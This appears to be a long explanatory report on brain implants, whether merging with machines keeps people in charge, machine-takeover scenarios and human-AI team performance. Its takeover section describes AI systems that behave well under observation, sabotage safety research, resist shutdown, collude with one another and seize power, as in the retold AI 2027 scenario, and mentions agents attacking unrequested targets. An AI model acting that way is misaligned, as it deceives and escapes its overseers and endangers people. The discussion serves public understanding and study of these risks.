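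Surgery is a big obstacle to giving healthy people brain implants. Electrodes work best right beside neurons, but they can damage tissue and cause scarring that weakens the signal over time. Sensors outside the head avoid this damage, but bone and skin weaken the signals that reach them.

Merge Labs and a rival, Bridge Neurotech, hope to use ultrasound instead. According to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026), Bridge's wearable device would bounce sound off moving red blood cells and infer neural activity from changes in blood flow. That would be safer than surgically implanted electrodes but probably slower, because blood flow lags behind neural activity by a second or more.

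Merge Labs wants to add proteins to neurons so that ultrasound can detect their activity more easily. This would presumably require gene therapy. Core Memory noted that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a large enough dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania said the work would "probably take many years".

Writing signals into the brain is harder than reading them. A decoder can learn from examples what a pattern of activity means, but engineers who want to write a signal have to create a useful pattern among neurons whose connections differ from person to person.

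Simple forms of writing signals into the nervous system already help some patients. Doctors use electrical stimulation to treat epilepsy, and Jiang cites an experiment in which artificial touch signals improved control of a robotic arm. Attempts to restore sight have gone much worse. Companies implanted electrodes in the eyes of people whose light-sensing cells had died, to pass on images from a camera. Zheng and Meister reported that all these patients remained legally blind and that the major companies had gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

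Writing a whole skill into the brain is a much more distant prospect. Jiang argues that playing the piano depends on a particular person's hands, muscles, hearing and years of corrected mistakes, so a pattern copied from one pianist's brain wouldn't fit someone else's. Stimulation might speed up practice but wouldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write in facts. A clerk would need such an implant to know the contents of 300 invoices without reading them.

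### Results and trials

The best evidence that people can use a brain implant in everyday life comes from one man with ALS. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, controlled the cursor on his own computer and kept a full-time job.

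When researchers asked the patient to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99 per cent of them right. In daily use, he marked 92 per cent of sentences as at least mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so even a 1 per cent error rate would put a mistake in roughly one sentence in ten. Other patients may do better or worse.

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. An accident had paralysed him from the neck down, and he had been using a stick in his mouth to tap a screen. A robot sewed fine threads into the part of his brain that controls movement, so that he could move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Vance wrote in *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE* magazine, that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". This is misleading, because the implant sends his intended movements to a computer.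 He can use it to open a chatbot in the same way that other people use a mouse.

By October 2026, only about 100 people worldwide had received an implanted interface in a trial, Infobae reported. In November, Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that companies use to seek permission to sell a device. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the company had worked with more than 30 participants and said that people with ALS might be eligible. Neuralink didn't announce how many people would join the trial or how long it would run. Such trials try to restore lost abilities, so they provide little evidence about what an implant would do for a healthy worker.

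### Bits per choice

Engineers compare interfaces by how many bits they carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues gave the usual formula for an interface that offers *N* options and selects the one the user wanted with probability *P*:

bits per choice = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1))

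The first term is the information each choice would carry if the system made no errors. The other two subtract the information lost to errors. If a user picks from 32 letters and symbols, a perfect system would carry log₂ 32, or 5 bits, per choice. At 90 per cent accuracy, the other two terms subtract about 0.14 and 0.83 bits, leaving about 4.0. At 50 per cent accuracy, about 1.5 bits would remain.

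*Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual* (2023) reports that a person with ALS used a brain-computer interface to run computer applications with six speech commands, at a median accuracy of 90.59 per cent over three months. Each command conveyed about 1.9 bits of information, out of a possible 2.6.

The formula assumes that the user is equally likely to want any of the options, which is badly wrong for language. If we apply it to the 2026 speech implant, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, 99 per cent accuracy and 56 words a minute, we get nearly 16 bits a second. But listeners can guess much of a sentence from what came before, so most words tell them far less than the formula supposes. Zheng and Meister count five characters to a word and about one bit to a character. Their method allows a fairer comparison with ordinary typing and speech, and with older implants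 that decoded attempted handwriting or speech:

| Channel | Speed | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Speech implant in daily use (2026) | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Older speech implant at its fastest | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Clear narration in English | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The 2026 implant is therefore about half as fast as an expert typist and a third as fast as a narrator. It is a huge gain for someone who can't speak, but it would be slower than dictation for a healthy person. Zheng and Meister also list an estimate of 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages. That figure is higher partly because it accounts only for how well each syllable predicts the next, which leaves out much of what makes a sentence predictable.

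### Would a faster link keep people in charge?

Implants will probably get faster, but Musk's argument also requires people to have much more to send than their fingers or voices can carry. Zheng and Meister think they don't. They compared tasks such as typing, memorising playing cards and competing at the video game *StarCraft*, and found that people handle about 10 bits a second, even though their senses take in about a billion.

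One of Zheng and Meister's examples separates thinking from moving. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In a record attempt of 12.78 seconds, the studying took about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor absorbed about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. If the hands were the main bottleneck, studying the cube should have taken much less time than turning it. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes it used, and that he "could just use a telephone".

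Ten bits a second is a rough figure. Their own list runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, and it leaves out activities such as dancing and dreaming, where it is hard to say what would count as information. The figure is also based on behaviour, and Jiang allows that a faster stream of plans or ideas might exist in the brain without showing in anything people do. Somebody would have to find and measure that stream before it could support the case for merger.

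In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom doubted that healthy people would gain much from brain implants. He argued that they could get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body, without the risk of infection or bleeding in the brain. He also argued that the eyes already deliver information very quickly, and that an implant wouldn't help with the hard part, which is making sense of it.

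Suppose the clerk takes 5 minutes to check a payment and 5 seconds to type her decision. An instant link would save the 5 seconds, or less than 2 per cent of the job. If the company wanted much faster decisions, the machine would have to make more of them.

It might do so by guessing what she wants. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects these interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". Such a system could be very quick if it acted on what the clerk seemed about to approve. But she might then be approving actions only by not objecting in time, which would be level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder.

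More bandwidth between people and machines doesn't guarantee more control. The finance director can stop all payments to a supplier with an instruction of a few dozen bits. Jiang explains that a short message can do so much because the speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation. The director's control depends less on bandwidth than on whether the agents obey her and whether she knows there is something to stop. Although a better link might bring her a warning sooner, it can't make the agents obey.

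### Could a link add thinking capacity?

Supporters can reply that besides carrying thoughts, the link could connect the brain to extra capacity for thinking, as Kurzweil hoped. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts that human thought is slow and suggests that thinking itself may be the best candidate for replacement. Angle runs Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

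Most of Angle's defence of fast implants, however, is about experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each decision contains one bit, but aiming and throwing involve far more information, and they are the fun part. He also warns that an AI copilot that moves a robotic limb for someone takes away their sense of being the one who acts. These are good reasons to build fast implants for paralysed people, but they have little to do with keeping pace with machines, because someone who plays for pleasure does not need to match one.

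To show that a link adds thinking capacity, researchers would have to compare people who use an AI system through an implant with people who use the same system through a screen. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the AI alone. The implant group would need to solve problems faster or better and notice when the system was wrong. Researchers could insert false answers and count how many each group rejected. If the implant group accepted more of them, the link would have given the machine more influence without improving the person's judgment. The speech and cursor trials tested whether people could communicate and control a computer, so they don't settle this question.

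### Would the person survive?

Even if such a link worked, machines might do so much of a person's thinking that it would be unclear whether the same person remained. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider challenged the idea that a person is essentially a pattern of information, like a program that can run on any computer. Kurzweil holds a version of this idea, pointing out that the body keeps replacing its matter while the person continues to exist.

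Schneider objects that a pattern can be copied. If a company scanned the clerk's brain without harming her and ran the copy on a computer, she and the copy would lead different lives, so they couldn't be the same individual. The clerk, still at her desk, would have no reason to think she had moved into the computer. If the scan had destroyed her brain, the copy would be exactly the same as in the first case, and it is hard to see how her death could turn it into her.

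A person might not survive having her neurons gradually replaced with chips, even if engineers swapped only a few each month and no single operation would obviously end her life. Nobody can say how many operations would be too many. Schneider also doubted that we can assume chips would support consciousness. If they didn't, a person who replaced the wrong parts of her brain might stop being conscious while her body went on talking normally.

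These doubts are a strong objection to copying a person but barely apply to a speech implant, which leaves the person's thinking in their own brain. They matter to anyone who hopes to keep pace with machines by merging with them, since that person presumably wants to survive the process. They might matter less to an employer who only needs the work done, whether by the clerk or her copy.

### Implants at work

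Competition could push workers to get brain implants even if no employer required them. Suppose an implant existed that let a clerk process 10% more invoices. The first clerk to get it would look better than her colleagues, who would then have a reason to get one too. Once they had all had brain surgery, none of them would have an advantage over the others.

Many people would still refuse an implant. Will Biederman, who founded Bridge Neurotech, told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in their head. Workers might therefore feel more pressure to wear a safe headset than to get an implant, because they would have less excuse to refuse.

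Leaving a job would also become harder. Evans, Robbins and Bryson expected employers to own most workplace AI, but a clerk who resigned couldn't return implanted electrodes the way she could return a laptop. If the employer stopped paying for the software, or the manufacturer closed, she might be left with a useless device in her head, like the patients whose eye implants were abandoned.

Cost could also divide workers. Most clerks could not afford a treatment that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a company that paid for it might expect years of service in return. Merge Labs says it wants its technology to reach as many people as possible, but it has no product yet. So far implants have reduced inequality between workers more than they have increased it, because they have gone to people whom paralysis had kept out of much ordinary work. The man with the speech implant was able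 to keep his full-time job.

An employer could learn much more from brain data than from the location and speed that a delivery app records. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth implant to a "side-channel probe", a device that picks up information nobody meant to send. Along with the intended command, the implant might detect the person's tiredness, emotion, focus of attention and actions she prepared but then cancelled. A clerk might welcome a warning that she was too tired to check payments, but she would not want the company to consider the same reading when deciding whom to dismiss.

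The readings could also mislead. Jiang notes that a word active in someone's brain may be only one of several they might say, and that software may detect a preference before the person is willing to stand by it. A manager who treated such signals as statements would hold the clerk to things she never said.

The Platform Work Directive's ban on processing emotional data seems to cover readings from an implant, but the invoice clerk doesn't work through a platform, so other laws would have to protect her. Her consent wouldn't be enough, because she depends on the company for her pay and may not feel free to refuse. A better safeguard would be an implant that kept the raw signals on the device and sent out only the commands she had confirmed, though it would be slower than one that acted on predictions without waiting for her confirmation.

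## Machine takeover

Musk and Altman recommended merging with machines largely because they feared what would happen otherwise. People usually call that outcome takeover, but they use the word for four different futures:

- **Full automation:** machines do all the paid work, and people still govern.
- **Gradual disempowerment:** people lose influence bit by bit, as companies, states and culture stop needing them.
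- **Seizure:** AI systems take power against people's wishes.
- **Willing handover:** people decide that machines should inherit the world, and let them.

Full automation isn't strictly a takeover, because people could still reverse it. This section includes it because it could become one, and because the four scenarios might look alike for years.

### Machines work, people govern

Under full automation, machines become cheaper than people at one job after another, including any new jobs that appear. Most people can no longer live on wages, so the government taxes the machines' owners and pays everyone an income. The invoice clerk stops working and votes on how large that income should be.

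Life without paid work could be good. Pensioners already live this way, and politicians court their votes. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, expects mass unemployment but blames the economic system, not the technology. "Rich people are going to use AI to replace workers," he said in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right about the cause, voters could in principle change the outcome.

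They could do so only if they kept their political power after their work had stopped mattering. Pensioners are only a partial test of this, because the soldiers, police officers and taxpayers around them are still people. Countries that live on oil are a closer comparison. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments with oil money depend less on their citizens and so can act more independently of them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil money doesn't always weaken democracy. But it may be wise to settle, while governments still need workers, who gets the machines' income.

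People could reverse full automation as long as elected governments could tax the machines' owners and the police and army obeyed those governments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which nobody shares the income and AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive.

### Losing influence gradually

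Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Companies grow and sell coffee because people spend their wages on it. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited how much damage they could do. An ideology that AI systems wrote and spread among themselves would not have this limit.

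Machines that replaced people in these roles would weaken all these ties. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that repairing one tie can weaken another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on the state more and it depends on them less. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to feed themselves even though the world is rich.

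Suppose the company that pays its invoices with agents earns a profit of $4 on every $100 of sales and spends $6 of that $100 on office staff. It could lose human control in three steps:

1. **Staff.** A rival replaces most of its office staff with agents, saves $5 on every $100 of sales and cuts its prices by $4. The company can match those prices and earn nothing, lose its customers, or automate too. It automates.
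2. **Managers.** The agents work faster than their supervisors can read, so software takes over assigning and checking the work. When the finance director retires, the company struggles to replace her. Few young people have trained as accountants, because they expected machines to take the job.
3. **The board's analysis.** The directors used to get their figures from managers, who sometimes disagreed with one another. Now an AI system writes the board's papers, compares five strategies and recommends one. The directors may reject it, but they rarely do, because it knows more than they do and has usually been right.

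In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board still has formal authority but has lost most of its real authority. After the first step, the company could have rehired its clerks within months. After the second, it would have needed outsiders, who would have had to learn the business from the software's records. By the third, the directors would probably have had to rely on the system even to judge whether they relied on it too much.

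No agent in this story disobeyed anyone, so making each AI system do what its owner wants wouldn't prevent the outcome. The story depends on competition so strong that companies that hold back lose out. A law could ease that pressure by requiring every company to keep managers who understand the business and can overrule the software, since no law-abiding domestic rival could then undercut the others by dismissing them. Kulveit and colleagues support rules of this kind but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries also compete with one another.

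Having human shareholders may not be a sufficient safeguard for the company either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership isn't enough to keep power during rapid change. England's landed aristocrats, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts like this one for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their power. The criticism is fair, because AI companies need chips, electricity, paying customers and some political stability. If millions of people lost their incomes and stopped buying things, or rioted, AI progress might stall and give them another chance to keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that an AI-powered police force could stop the riots before they had that effect.

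They list the tipping points as a question for research and don't say when it would be too late. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Seizing power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. If it knew people were watching, it would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to need their approval, so on this view good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety.

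Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned the idea into a dated story about an invented American company called OpenBrain:

1. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person.
2. Agent-4's training has mostly rewarded success at tasks and could check honesty only in narrow areas. It ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down.
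3. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, but no proof. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and in October an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.
4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they come to depend on it.
5. In 2028 the American and Chinese armed forces both give their AI systems more control, each fearing the other. The following year the two systems propose a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves.
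6. In 2030 the AI system that replaced them both kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The story depends on training giving an AI system goals that its makers didn't intend and can't detect with confidence, and on AI research accelerating so much that they have only months to respond. People could have reversed course most easily at the October vote. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which they have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Even then, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still shut it down.

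In *AI 2027*, people have cures for most diseases and a generous income from the state between 2028 and 2030. A voter in 2029 would think she was living through the best form of full automation.

A story with this much detail is unlikely to come true exactly as written. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group wanted the story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed, and thought a specific hypothesis was valuable even if it was unlikely. The group also wrote an ending in which the committee slows down and people stay in control. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks in 2026. That was a similar choice on a small scale, but a pause that short is much easier than giving up the lead.

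Critics often object that a takeover requires a machine obsessed with a single goal. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, includes a reply that this single-mindedness is a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption. *AI 2027* doesn't rely on the claim, because its AI, Agent-4, has a jumble of drives, as people do, and most of them are easier to satisfy with more power.

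### Handing over willingly

Some people would welcome machine successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He expected people to benefit from their work for a while and then, like ageing parents, fade away as the machines made lives of their own. Moravec thought little had to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

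Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, thinks people should prepare for this succession instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think it will happen: humanity has no single government or point of view, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

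Sutton and Kulveit's group both expect competition to favour machines and doubt that people will coordinate to stop it, but they disagree about whether the result would be a loss. Moravec and Sutton think the future can be good without people, as long as what people value about intelligence continues.

Nobody knows whether the successors would feel anything. Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it. Schneider's doubts about conscious chips matter more here than they did for brain implants, because everyone's future would depend on the answer. Consent is also a problem, because a researcher who is content to leave the world to machines isn't entitled to decide for other people or their children.

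A handover could be the easiest takeover to reverse at first, because people could transfer powers in stages and take them back if the machines used them badly. They could no longer do this once the machines controlled enough property and force to stop them.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the view of AI as a separate species that might surpass us. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but remained under human control. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat it.

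Their prediction relies on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. In slides with the essay's title, Narayanan stressed the gap between models and products, warning that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to connect it to patients' records, train the staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. This takes years, during which people can find faults and change the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and controlling AI.

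*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But gradual early effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, or that its effects will stay gradual.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against machines seizing power within a few years, since slow adoption would leave people in charge of most hospitals, power stations and armies. One gap is that an AI laboratory can start using its own new model immediately. The case is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which needs no sudden jump. The imaginary company could take 20 years over its three steps and still end up with a board that can't judge the company's strategy.

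Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence at all. In talks since 2023 he has argued that they write one piece of text at a time and that mistakes build up. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* pieces is right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 5,000 pieces less than 1 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from them. It describes programming agents poorly, because they now run tests, notice failures and go back. LeCun's broader complaint is that text teaches a machine too little about the physical world, which doesn't depend on the formula. But he wants to build machines that learn from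 video and other sensory data, so even if he is right about language models, the danger may still come later from another design.

LeCun also thinks intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Bostrom's argument doesn't require such a wish, because a machine might seek power as a means to finish its work.

### Can AI keep speeding up AI?

How long people have to respond depends partly on what happens when AI systems do AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. In a "self-sustaining acceleration", AI systems keep progress accelerating even if outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power, do not grow. In an "intelligence explosion", capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. No real system could reach infinity, but the mathematics shows which way a process is heading.

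Even fully automated research might slow down. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability also doubles the research the AI systems get through, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the last:

| Research needed for each doubling | Time taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 months … | Endless doublings would fit into 48 months |
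| Twice the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 months … | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times the last | 12, 18, 27, 41 months … | Progress slows |

In all three rows, machines do all the research. Two of the paper's nine co-authors wrote in notes published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, that the most uncertain relationship is how much progress in algorithms speeds up as models improve. The table is based on an assumption about this. They also listed possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and the time experiments take. They didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They called their estimates very loose.

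*AI 2027* already assumes large bottlenecks. In its scenario, 300,000 AI copies that think 50 times as fast as people do as much thinking as 15 million researchers, but algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast, mainly because OpenBrain lacks the computing power for more experiments. Economists who expect tighter bottlenecks, like those that have kept faster coding from producing many more software releases, would lower that estimate further.

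Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found a further obstacle to what the first row describes. Growth can't shoot up to infinity unless the time from one improved system to the next shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, there could be no more than 12 generations in a year. Ord showed that growth could still be faster than exponential. The obstacle offers limited reassurance, since people could lose control long before growth became infinite.

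*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates improvement in the models from their effects on the economy and society, which also depend on adoption. A laboratory's models could improve very quickly over a year while most companies were still learning to use the previous model.

### What AI leaders said in 2026

In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

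Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, getting companies in democracies to coordinate, and then seeking agreement with other countries, including China. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down, and Chinese critics described the plan as a way to hold China back.

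Some readers took the essay as marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would gain if investors thought its product was powerful enough to be dangerous. Paul Christiano's change of mind is harder to explain that way. Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He called the risk "meaningful" but didn't say that loss of control was likely.

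By the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing a legal speed limit to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

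Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the waiting period but estimated, using his group's model, that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures assume that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, and Lifland called them highly uncertain. He wanted an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. He and Amodei disagree about pausing largely because Amodei thinks a year or two of extra safety work could make a large difference, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary, longer than America's lead over China.

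### Forecasts

Forecasts of takeover are often about different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarises an older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of mental work to automating all of it. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who expects industries to automate until they can run without people.

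| Forecaster | Forecast | Spread or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2.9 years from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of mental tasks to AI that could do all of them | 80 per cent interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years; the clock starts at 20 per cent |
| *AI 2027* | About a year from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats people at every task | Up to about 5 times faster or slower; 2027 was the most likely year when they published, but their medians were later |
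| Critch | A 50 per cent chance that people gradually cede control and die out | Applies after AGI exists; 40 of the 50 points fall between 2030 and 2040 |
| A researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, quoted in The Indian Express | A more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans | Within the next decade |

The durations have wide ranges, and Davidson's longest is about 15 times his shortest. The probabilities of extinction are personal judgments, with no record of past cases to test them against.

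### What would change the odds

Some of the signs below come from measurements Kulveit and colleagues recommend, such as how much AI systems spend without supervision. Others follow from the premises of each argument.

| | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| **Full automation under human government** | Labour's share of national income falls steadily, and voters win and keep a share of the machines' income | People keep finding new paid work that machines do worse, or governments cut support once they no longer need workers |
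| **Gradual disempowerment** | Boards can't explain their own strategies, AI systems spend more without approval, and legislators can't follow the laws they pass | Companies with strong human oversight stay competitive, or countries agree on rules and enforce them |
| **Seizure** | AI systems sabotage safety research or hide their abilities, and capabilities double faster without extra computing power | Researchers learn to detect hidden goals reliably, or companies shut down valuable systems on suspicion alone |
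| **Willing handover** | Governments let AI systems own property or hold office, and many people come to see them as heirs | Good evidence emerges that machines feel nothing, or voters insist on keeping the final say |

A long stall in AI progress, despite more chips and money, would make all four less likely in the near term. A few years without a disaster would be weaker evidence against them, especially against seizure, because an AI system waiting for a chance to seize power would also behave well.

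## Does a person with a machine do better than the machine alone?

The imaginary company that lost human control in three steps began by replacing its clerks with cheaper agents. It would have had a reason to keep the clerks if they and the agents together did better work than agents alone. If mixed teams do no better, they will probably last only where the law requires them, customers insist on them or machines cost too much.

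Most experiments test for augmentation, an improvement on the person alone. The company needs to know about synergy, in which the two together do better than either would alone. Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, for instance, couldn't test for synergy because no agent worked alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, a review of chess research, write the difference as two subtractions, where *P* is performance, *H* the person and *A* the machine:

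augmentation = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)

synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)}

The "max" picks whichever of the two did better alone. A team can therefore show augmentation and still fall short of synergy, as happened in one of two tasks that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, use as examples. The same researchers had run both, with the same kind of screen and an equally accurate machine:

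| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The machine made people 14 points more accurate on the hotel reviews, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the machine alone. With the birds, the team was more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer over the machine's.

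### Two large syntheses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which may have measured accuracy, speed or the quality of an essay. Vaccaro and colleagues put these results on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If *g* is 0.5, the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

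Their 2024 analysis covered 370 effects, or measured differences in performance, from 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. Every experiment tested people alone, the machine alone and the two together. The average effect of the combination was 0.64 compared with people alone, but −0.23 compared with whichever did better alone, the people or the machine. The machines helped people, but using only the better performer would usually have worked better.

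The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both the person and the machine when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the machine when the machine was better (*g* = −0.54). Teams lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they had to create something, though the gain was based on only 34 effects and could have been due to chance. Showing people the machine's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

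Most of those machines were older systems that classified or predicted things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October for generative AI, with almost entirely different experiments:

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effects comparing the team with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average *g* against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
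| Effects comparing the team with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Average *g* against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last row doesn't prove that teams are getting worse, because the margins of error overlap, the tasks differ, and the 171 effects come from only 54 experiments. Leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks the loss to −0.20. Still, synergy hasn't become normal, even though machines are much more capable.

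In the update, the machine added more to people's performance when it was stronger than the person and when it explained its answers. Online crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Teams that divided the work did better than other teams, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such conditions separately and didn't correct for the number of tests, so they treat these conditions as ideas for experiments, not as causes.

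AI agents did nearly all the work of the update. Starting from a set of known papers, they followed citations to 15,495 records, chose 2,403 to read in full, kept 420 and extracted the figures. They will keep adding new studies. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that AI is less reliable at extracting data than at screening, and sometimes leaves out results or invents numbers. Vaccaro and her co-authors checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did an agent from a different AI company. That agent agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after full reading, and found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. Finding no such errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but up to about a tenth of the papers could still contain them.

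Other weaknesses would remain even if the agents had made no mistakes. The researchers accepted only peer-reviewed work in English, and peer review takes time, so the experiments lag behind the newest models. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when journals prefer positive results. Comparing the team with the better of the person and the machine is also slightly harsh on the team. If the two are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment may have been lucky, and the team has to beat that score.

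### Errors put right and right answers overturned

A finance director can't tell from an average whether her own clerk improves on the agent. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out the condition under which a person does improve on a machine, and checking it requires only counting.

Start with the machine's score. The person can raise it only where the machine was wrong and the final answer is right. She can lower it only where the machine was right and the final answer is wrong. So:

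team's right answers = machine's right answers + machine errors put right − right machine answers overturned

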